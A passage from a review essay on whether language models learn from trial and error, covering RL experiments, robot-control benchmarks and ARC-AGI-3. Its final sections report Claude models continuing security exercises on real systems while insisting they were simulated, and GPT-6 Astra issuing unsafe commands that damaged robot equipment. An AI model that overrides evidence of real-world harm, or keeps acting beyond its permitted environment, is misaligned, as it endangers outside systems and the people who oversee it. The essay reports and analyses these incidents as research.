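Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made switching rarer in the records by adding games played by a stubborn player, who kept turning the key until it had failed four times. When one in every 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, models learned to switch in nine out of ten training runs with small groups. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In these runs, the models kept earning rewards with the key, which usually worked, and RL cut their already small tendency to try the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

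Each model faced nine kinds of obstacle. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of them, in 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in only 19 did it learn to switch on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general tendency to abandon a tool that keeps failing, so success on one kind of obstacle carried over to the others.

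The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups with a successful attempt. With GRPO, a group can help a model learn to switch only if at least one attempt in it switches at the right time and wins. If each attempt does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Summing this over a run's groups gives the expected number of successful groups. When that number was about 35, the model had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 successful groups expected, and about nine in ten with 80.

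The number of attempts matters less than how they are divided. If 102,400 attempts are divided into groups of four, a model trains on 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of which have a changed rule. In groups of 256, it trains on only 400 problems, about 20 of which have a changed rule. Even if all 20 of those groups contained a success, the total would be below 35. Only one of ten runs with groups of 256 learned to switch, but all ten did when the researchers showed the model the same 400 problems eight times each.

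More training also worked in the case that had looked hopeless, the models whose records showed one switch in 232 decisions. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly as predicted from the count. The researchers estimate that if switching were ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original budget for a 50% chance of learning it. When they divided the same extended budget into eight fresh starts from the base model, only three of ten models learned to switch in any of them, compared with nine of ten in one uninterrupted run.

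The researchers' claim that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what it "sees succeed" holds for the general habit, but how rare is too rare depends on how much training is available. Critics who stress consequences would predict that a text-trained model keeps repeating a failed action until later training rewards it for changing course. In this game, that happened when the model's training text was full of stubborn players, but not when the text showed people changing course at sensible moments.

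It is hard to say which kind of text real models were trained on. Instructions mostly describe the method that works, a reporting bias similar to the one in writing about bananas and sheep. But forum threads about broken software often show people giving up on one fix and trying another.

The exact threshold of 35 applies only to this game and this training method. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. The number of groups remained the best predictor when the researchers changed the learning rate, model size and other details, though some changes doubled or tripled the number needed. They also found that OLMo-3-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, switched less readily when its initial preference for a tool was stronger. They couldn't train it with RL because it didn't play whole games reliably enough.

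### Having the parts without the whole

A model may know everything a task requires and still never combine it. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) separated knowing operations from combining them, using puzzles about five-digit numbers. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. Another adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test puzzle required a sequence of two to four operations that included both of these.

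Qu trained small language models on different examples, then gave them all the same RL. The table shows the share of puzzles that two of the models solved in one attempt, averaged over three RL runs.

| Examples before RL | Qwen3, before RL | Qwen3, after RL | Gemma, before RL | Gemma, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
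| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 98.9% |

After learning the operations separately, both models performed each one almost perfectly but failed every combined test puzzle in 64 attempts. RL then taught Gemma to combine the operations but did not help Qwen3. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training puzzles at least once before RL began. These chance successes were enough for Gemma to start learning from RL, though a test on 150 other puzzles had found none.

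Qu uses these results to explain why studies of RL seem to disagree. If a model has the necessary skills and sometimes produces a complete solution, RL can make such solutions more frequent. This fits most of what Yue and colleagues found. If the model has the skills but almost never combines them, RL may produce behaviour that looks new, provided that a success occurs early enough. If the model lacks a skill, it probably needs examples before RL can help.

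That is a sensible way to reconcile the studies, but the experiment only partly supports it. Whether complete solutions ever appeared predicted the results well, but Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to improve that prediction. Some models that learned an operation only from combined examples could use it in a sequence but failed when asked to perform it alone, so testing for a skill directly can miss it even when the model has it.

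Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reach a similar view through mathematics borrowed from physics. RL often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If p(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of that penalty, the best distribution after training is:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

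For two answers a and b, this means:

new odds of a over b = old odds × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Suppose "walk" is originally 1,000 times as likely as "drive", and "drive" earns one more point of reward. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "drive" by about 22,000, making it about 22 times as likely as "walk". With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and "walk" remains about 370 times as likely. Weakening the penalty can therefore make an ability seem new when the original model already had it at low probability.

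The formula multiplies an answer's existing probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. But language models almost never give a sequence of words a probability of exactly zero, so Li and Liu ask instead whether a behaviour lies within a model's "accessible support", meaning what it can produce with a realistic amount of sampling, searching and training. They call training elicitation when it raises the probability of behaviour within that range, and creation when it extends the range. RL can do either, and so can imitation, depending on whose work the model imitates.

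The formula describes where training would end if it took every answer's reward into account. In practice, RL uses only the rewards of answers the model has tried. In the key-and-chest game, using the hammer after two failures always had the higher expected reward, but most models whose pretraining text rarely showed this choice never learned to make it.

This also suggests that RL could improve answers to the car wash question in the fifteen of Wunderlich's models that sometimes answered correctly, because GRPO would have successes to reinforce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly without help, so training on its unaided attempts would probably teach it nothing. With Jo's four-step prompt, however, it answered correctly in 17 of 20 attempts. A developer could use such a prompt to produce correct answers and then train the model to give them without the prompt. Nobody in these studies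 tested this method on everyday judgement, but it would require only knowledge that the model evidently already had.

### Training on mistakes alone

GRPO ignores a group in which every attempt fails, but other methods can learn from it. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, and their mathematics model improved almost as much from these penalties alone as from standard RL. They also tried training only on correct answers. The table shows the results on the same mathematics test as the number of attempts increases.

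| | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 63.2% | 88.4% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |

Rewards alone made the model repeat its successful solutions and abandon many others. Penalties preserved the variety of its solutions, but at 256 attempts the model solved exactly the same share of problems as before training. On this test, at least, suppressing mistakes made good answers easier to reach without adding any that the original model couldn't find.

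A second experiment shows selection more directly, because the model was already known to have the ability. Qwen3-4B can work through a problem at length before answering or skip this "thinking" stage, and it scored 94.5% on the test with thinking switched on. When Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off, penalising wrong answers alone raised its score to 94.0%. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement, apparently because it strengthened the model's usual short approach before the model could shift to the better one.

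The mathematics explains why penalties depend so heavily on what the model already knows. When a token with probability p gets a penalty, training raises the score of each alternative in proportion to:

p × (the alternative's current probability)

In the earlier example of the broken glass, if each suggestion were a single token, the penalty would push up sweeping (at 40%) 4,000 times as strongly as putting on thick gloves (at, say, 0.01%). If the most likely alternative were to pick up the pieces with bare feet, the penalty would mainly raise the probability of that.

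The Qwen models in these experiments were unusually good at mathematics and so had plenty of decent alternatives to the answers that were penalised. Even so, their performance fell noticeably after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone. Adding rewards at a tenth of their usual strength prevented the decline and raised first-attempt accuracy to 76.6%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may need some positive examples to stay stable.

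*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do. It also describes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. In everyday judgement too, a model probably has more to learn from advice that leaves out one hidden constraint than from advice that is absurd throughout.

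Penalties alone might have helped the models that kept turning the key, since making one tool less likely leaves little except the other. This is a guess, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested only GRPO and its variants. A penalty on the whole attempt would also have discouraged the first turn of the key, which was sensible. An agent whose command fails on a real computer can choose from thousands of others, some of which delete files. Telling it only that the last command was wrong does very little to help it choose among them.

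## Language models controlling robots

In most robots that use a language model, the model interprets the request and plans the steps, such as finding a sponge and taking it to the table. A separate controller, trained on robot data, turns each step into movements of the wheels, arm and gripper. Many current controllers are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements.

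This division resembles a compromise between the two sides of the dispute, since the model plans using what it learned from text and the robot's movements are learned through practice. But robots also fail for reasons that have little to do with common sense. A model may misread a picture, lose track of its location, or have only clumsy commands for moving the robot. A failure bears directly on the dispute only if it happens because the model lacks everyday knowledge or doesn't use it.

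### Multiplying what is useful by what is possible

An early system called SayCan shows why the division arose. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, pointed out that a language model asked to help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner. That is no use to a robot that can't operate one. They therefore gave their robot, which had one arm and a wheeled base, a fixed list of short skills. Google's PaLM estimated how likely each skill was to be a sensible next step. A second function, learned from robot experience, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill in its current situation. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

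score = p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(robot succeeds at skill | situation)

Suppose someone reports a spill while no sponge is in view. PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5, "find a sponge" 0.4 and "go to the table" 0.1. The second function, in effect a learned judgement of affordances, puts the robot's chances of success at 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95. The products are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.095, so the robot looks for a sponge. With PaLM's probabilities alone, it would have tried to pick up a sponge that wasn't in view. Once a sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises and the robot selects that skill next.

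In a mock kitchen, human raters judged the robot's plan correct for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot carried out 74%. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were correct. The drop was largest on 11 requests that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where the share of correct plans fell from 64% to 18%. When Ahn and colleagues gave whole instructions straight to the controller, without PaLM, the robot completed none of them.

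The researchers attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the estimates of success. PaLM often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects, and it struggled with requests such as a snack that isn't an apple. These are failures of language and planning, and later models have improved a lot at both. Movement was the bigger problem when the researchers added tasks with drawers. The robot planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them.

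Collecting the robots' experience took a lot of work. Over 11 months, people steered ten robots by remote control through 68,000 demonstrations. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, from which the researchers kept about 12,000 successes as further examples to imitate. The estimates of success came from RL in simulation, which also started from demonstrations because RL needs some early successes to learn from, whether it is training a robot or a language model.

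### Finding food in a simulated arena

Two years later, *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro direct control of a simulated body. It used Animal-AI, a set of tests adapted from experiments on animals, in which a player collects green and yellow balls and avoids dangers such as red zones. The easiest level only requires reaching a ball. Harder ones require remembering a ball that has gone out of sight or using an object as a tool. Each model tried 40 tasks three times, with four tasks from each of the ten levels.

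The models completed some tasks on the first two levels and few after that. A group of 59 children aged six to ten did much better overall on the same tasks. The models never beat the ten best entrants to a 2019 competition, which were RL agents that had trained in this environment. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no clear difference.

The interface could explain much of this. The children controlled the player moment by moment, while the models wrote short scripts, such as an order to turn 180 degrees, and saw a single picture after each script finished. A model could therefore turn past the food without seeing it. Mecattaf and colleagues report that the models often lined up almost correctly with a ball and then just missed it. The models also had at most 30 scripts per task and started every task afresh, while the children could learn from one task to the next. A model that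 can barely steer will fail the hidden-ball tests whether or not it has learned that hidden objects still exist.

### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., October 2025) removes most of the difficulty of movement. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera, a tray and no arms. They chose from simple actions such as driving forward, going to a point on a map, taking a photo and sending a message. They had five attempts at each of six office delivery tasks. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the office. The table shows the success rates of four of the six models.

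| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
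| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 95% |

Weak spatial planning explains the kitchen task fairly well. The robot could travel at most four metres at a time, and the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute even Claude's 60% to luck, because repeated failures sometimes let the robot drift around the corner. In one attempt to find the butter, Claude identified the right bag as a candidate, turned to get a better view, overshot, and gave up because it was lost. *Butter-Bench* counts this as a failure, although the model had identified the relevant clue. The developers' account, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, also treats poor spatial awareness as the main problem.

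Waiting for the recipient is a better test of common sense. A delivery has a hidden constraint much like the one in the car wash question, because somebody has to take the butter off the tray. In one run, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and left for its charger six seconds later, before the recipient could reply. Poor vision or steering does not explain leaving so soon. However, people also failed this task a third of the time, and the models were instructed to ask questions only when necessary because everyone was busy. The task where the recipient had moved is harder to interpret, because a model also had to recognise from a photo that nobody was at the desk.

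Two similar incidents on stairs had different causes. In the first, a model drove the robot down the stairs, and it began avoiding them once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. It apparently had the relevant knowledge about wheels and stairs but lacked information about its own body. In the second, a model trying to warn people about some stairs moved closer to photograph them and drove over the edge because it controlled the robot badly.

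Google tuned Gemini ER 1.5 for reasoning about robots and their surroundings, yet it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not improve practical intelligence, but the evidence is weak. The tuned model succeeded in eight of 30 attempts, compared with 12 of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three of the tuned model's failures on the full delivery task came from asking too many questions. Its response times also resembled those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may not have been built from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fair test would compare the same model before and after tuning.

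### A robot dog and a beach ball

Language models did much better in Anthropic's second test with a four-legged robot, though the work was rather different. In August 2025, two teams of employees without robotics expertise had tried to program the robot dog to fetch a beach ball, one team with help from Claude Opus 4.1 and one without. Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. Humans only plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and moves to the next task.

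Both teams had completed four of these tasks. The team with Claude took 181 minutes in total and the other team took 361 minutes, while Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. Its work included connecting to the robot's sensors and detecting the ball, which it did without special training in robotics, according to Ilie and colleagues.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball to knock it home, then pushed with too little control. The difficulty was seeing the ball go off course and correcting the next push quickly enough. The plan was reasonable, so the failure doesn't suggest that the model didn't know balls roll. After some practice, people managed to nudge the ball home with a hand-held controller. The original teams' programs also failed, but a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked.

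Most of the successful work was software engineering, which people have written a lot about. Ilie and colleagues note that none of their tasks required a model to develop the low-level control that moves a robot's joints.

### What robot controllers learn from

Companies that build robot controllers rely mainly on recordings of physical movement. Xiaomi (2026) first trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of people handling objects with hand-held grippers, without a robot. It later added data from real robots, including more than 7,200 hours from people's homes. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained first on 50,000 hours of first-person video of human activity, then on robot data.

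GEN-1, by the company Generalist, goes furthest in this direction. Remix Reality (2026) reports that it was trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction data. Much of this came from devices people wore during everyday activities, as the research firm Sacra explains, and some came from robots. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* (2026) says that about 99% of the model's parameters were trained from scratch, so it can have inherited little from an existing language model.

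Text plays a larger part in the training of Meituan-Robotics-0. The model learned from 147 million samples combining images and language, as well as 15,060 hours of robot movement, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026).

| | First stage of training | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 hours of people handling objects | Real-robot data, including 7,200 hours from homes, and more human recordings |
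| Open-HumanWAM | 50,000 hours of first-person human video | Training on robots |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours of physical interaction by people and robots | RL, and about an hour of robot data for each new task |
| Meituan-Robotics-0 | 147 million image-and-language samples, 15,060 hours of robot movement | Practice on real robots with human corrections |

These recipes do include trial and error, but only in their later stages. In Meituan's method, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the model learns from both the movements the person replaced and the correction. The correction shows the model a better action, which a penalty alone would not do. Mistakes do less harm in simulation. Robots have long learned to walk in simulators, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes NVIDIA and its partners now using simulators to teach them delicate work such as aligning gears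 and connecting cables.

These training recipes don't fully support either side. The companies evidently needed more than text, as critics of text-only learning would expect. But most of the extra data shows people or robots performing tasks, so the models learn largely by imitation, much as language models do in pretraining. The people in the recordings had learned through their own trial and error years earlier.

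### Language models that move the arms themselves

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could control a robot without a trained controller. They gave models camera images and had them choose where to move each gripper next and whether to open or close it. Ordinary geometric software converted these choices into joint movements. They used RoboDojo, a test with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

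OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 22.5% over 2,100 attempts, weighted by type of task. It scored higher than all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard, including Xiaomi's at 13.9% and Meituan's at 9.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% through the same interface. The language models received written task descriptions that the specialised models did not, so the comparison is not entirely even. Astra's results also varied widely between tasks.

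| | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Stack blocks as described | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4.0% | 46.0% |

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the request and worst when it was moving precisely. In a tile game, it correctly chose the tile that matched its opponent's but failed to complete the task in all 50 attempts, while the best specialised model succeeded 90% of the time. When building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

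Zhang and colleagues call such weaknesses limits of "physical commonsense". Generalist uses the same term for an intuition of physics that has become reflex and muscle memory. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of common sense, since someone wearing thick gloves may knock over a tower without having lost common sense. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't distinguish missing physical knowledge from limits of the model's perception or the interface.

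In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models control real robot arms. Each model got 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting objects in a safe, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models earned 45% to 48% of the available points, which included credit for partly finished tasks. The models usually identified the right next step and how to recover from a failed action, but they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as launching a pen lid out of reach. Two weaker models closed the gripper on nothing in about 60% of their attempted grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger ones.

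The bowls did test practical sense, because their walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether or not it held one. Only lifting the gripper would show whether it held a bowl. The stronger models consistently made this check, while the weaker ones often wasted actions regrasping a bowl they already held. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25%.

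Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't last, since a score of 48% can double only once. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the attempts from video, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favour. Even so, such fast improvement is some evidence against the view that only bodily practice can teach a model to guide a robot. As with written questions about the physical world, it doesn't show that text alone was enough, and in this case the developers may also have trained the models on robot data.

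*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra's results depended strongly on the test conditions. Before each task, Astra could study the demonstrations that specialised models train on and write itself notes and small programs. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions it reached 81.9% on RoboDojo. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success, so many of its failures under the normal limit were attempts that could have succeeded with more steps. Astra also did worse when it had to set the angle of each joint than when it could specify where the gripper should go.

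Real robots leave less room for error because they wear out, have to work at a reasonable speed and can break things. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own trials on real robot arms after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. It seemed to them that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

Some of the remaining failures do look like lapses of common sense. In a prototype household test without demonstrations, Astra concentrated on its current step and lost track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. It can presumably explain why people close refrigerators, so this is another case of failing to use knowledge it has. It also struggled to work out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms operate. Pretraining may help little with a latch that nobody has described, in which case the robot has to learn how the latch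 works by pulling on it.

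## Learning from consequences during a task

A robot can learn to open an unfamiliar latch by trial and error without being retrained. It can pull, see that nothing moves, and try lifting instead, while its parameters stay the same. A chatbot does much the same when it reads an error message and corrects its command. If language models do this well, trial and error is still necessary, but much of it happens during the task rather than during training. Pretraining would then have to teach models how to learn from results, as well as facts about the world.

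This falls short of what Silver and Sutton want from an era of experience, because a model loses what it learns this way when the task ends unless someone records it.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a text predictor can learn from what it does. The paper distinguishes between predicting an expert and acting in the expert's place. Suppose one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and a model is trained on records of an expert who always knew which was which. Anyone who sees the expert reach for the left box can conclude that the prize is there. When the model reaches for the left box itself, it will also predict that the prize is there, even though it picked at random. The paper calls this self-delusion.

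In a longer example, the mistake survives a failure. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows the best machine and plays it in 60% of rounds, and each of the others in 10%. A model that imitates the expert doesn't know which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a probability of 20%. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, its probability that machine 3 is the best becomes:

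(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

Losing has made the model more confident in machine 3, because an expert's choice would be stronger evidence for the machine than one loss is against it. The correct calculation leaves out the expert's habits (the 0.6 and the 0.1), since the expert had no part in the choice:

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) = 8%

With the first calculation, the model's chance of playing machine 3 again rises from 20% to 27%. With the second, it falls to 14%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs with each calculation. In one run with the mistake, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it also settled on a wrong machine. In all three correct runs, the model ended up playing mostly the best machine.

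This would produce an agent that repeats failed actions, as critics like Sutton expect. It could also make an agent careless. An engineer who types a command to wipe a database has usually checked that the database is a test copy. A model that learned from such engineers may treat its own command as evidence that somebody did the check.

Ortega and colleagues accept that the effect is small when the model's observations make the situation clear. An error message that identifies the problem, for example, makes delusion unlikely. They also describe a remedy, in which an expert watches the model during training and shows, after each of its choices, what the right action would have been. Recorded demonstrations can't generally replace the expert, because if the model chooses differently from the person in the record, the record no longer shows what would have happened next.

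### Experts who start out ignorant

The expert in these examples knows the answer before the record begins. In a lot of real writing, such as a laboratory report or a forum thread about a broken printer, the writers start out not knowing the answer and the text shows how they found it. The scripted player in the key-and-chest experiment also knew only what the record showed, which may be why models learned from the record when to switch tools.

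In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to imitate this kind of expert. Each episode had five quantities, A to E, and new rules for how they affected one another. The expert changed each quantity in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. During training, the networks only copied records of these episodes and never tried anything themselves.

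In all the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the networks on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. The networks ran the experiments, found the new connection and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. In a harder version, only five of ten quantities mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The networks learned to test exactly those five, including combinations that were never tested in the training records. They still had to make changes to the system themselves during the test, because observing it wasn't enough.

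The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object in a group won a reward, and it could alter objects to check. The prompt contained four worked episodes, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could then handle an episode in which the third property mattered, but only when the worked episodes included explanations or written reasoning.

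This is the most direct evidence that pretraining alone can teach a language model to experiment, but it is rather limited. Chinchilla chose from a list of options, and the researchers selected example episodes that worked well on the two familiar properties. A base model that experiments after four good demonstrations might never experiment without them, for instance when a boiler won't start. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

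The two papers are compatible. Imitation misleads a model when the text omits what the expert knew, but it can work when the text shows how the expert learned it. Web text contains plenty of both kinds, and nobody seems to have measured how much of each a language model is trained on.

### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this kind of learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple visual games. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels add new rules to the ones a player has already worked out. According to *VISTA* (2026), a model gets full credit for a level if it finishes in no more actions than the human baseline, partial credit if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish.

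When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0% and 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. ARC Prize, which makes the test, examined such failures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that one control turned a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. In another, it finished the first level by luck with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then kept to that idea on the second level and never recovered. Knowledge from pretraining got in the way when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

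Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but in long games the oldest moves disappeared too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to everyone and weren't developed for the benchmark.

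Another part of people's advantage came from perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text. In these versions, people lost the advantage in number of steps they had in the originals.

The table shows how quickly the scores on the non-public games then rose. The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
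|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5, May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize. In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI shares the top ranks with Gemini 4 Carbon (99.1%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.7%).

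According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished each level, from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra wrote itself compact notes on where things were, what each control did and what to do next.

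The models' parameters did not change between moves, so anything they learned about a game came from playing it. That is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that nothing can surprise a language model, but it is much weaker evidence about where the skill came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment work together, and the model had a great deal of RL before it saw any of these games. Earlier models also had RL and scored under 1%, so RL in general was not sufficient, but some of the newer training may have rewarded this sort of exploration. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same games would help settle where the skill came from.

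The games are also unusually forgiving. Their rules are fixed, there is always a definite goal, and a bad move usually wastes only an action. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but said the key question is how robust the ability is. He suspected that open-ended real tasks would still cause plenty of trouble.

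### Signs that the surroundings were real

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Signs of this appeared during the task, and a model that learned from them would have stopped.

Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on that reasoning. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. But separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the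 evidence when nothing depended on the answer. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found the model reckless, because it was willing to continue when its actions might do harm.

Anthropic also re-ran parts of the task with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, which is the kind of experiment Lampinen and colleagues hoped for. It concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised the mistake and stopped at once, although in most re-runs it continued.

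These models were not much worse at noticing things than the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3. The difference may be that in a game, finding out that a theory is wrong brings the player closer to winning, whereas here it would have meant giving up on the task. RL that rewards finishing could plausibly make a model good at learning from evidence that helps it finish and bad at learning from evidence that it should stop. Self-delusion might also contribute, if the model treated each of its statements that the surroundings were simulated as evidence for the next. Both ideas are speculative. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and didn't find one, and rates of biased reasoning did not rise during the RL runs it examined.

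The models' instructions were false, which partly excuses their behaviour. They also kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But out-of-date or mistaken descriptions of systems are fairly common in ordinary work, as in the case of the deleted DataTalks.Club database.

### Running a shop

Running a business has constant consequences, since a shopkeeper who sets prices too low loses money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop recovered under Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, until weeks with a loss became rare.

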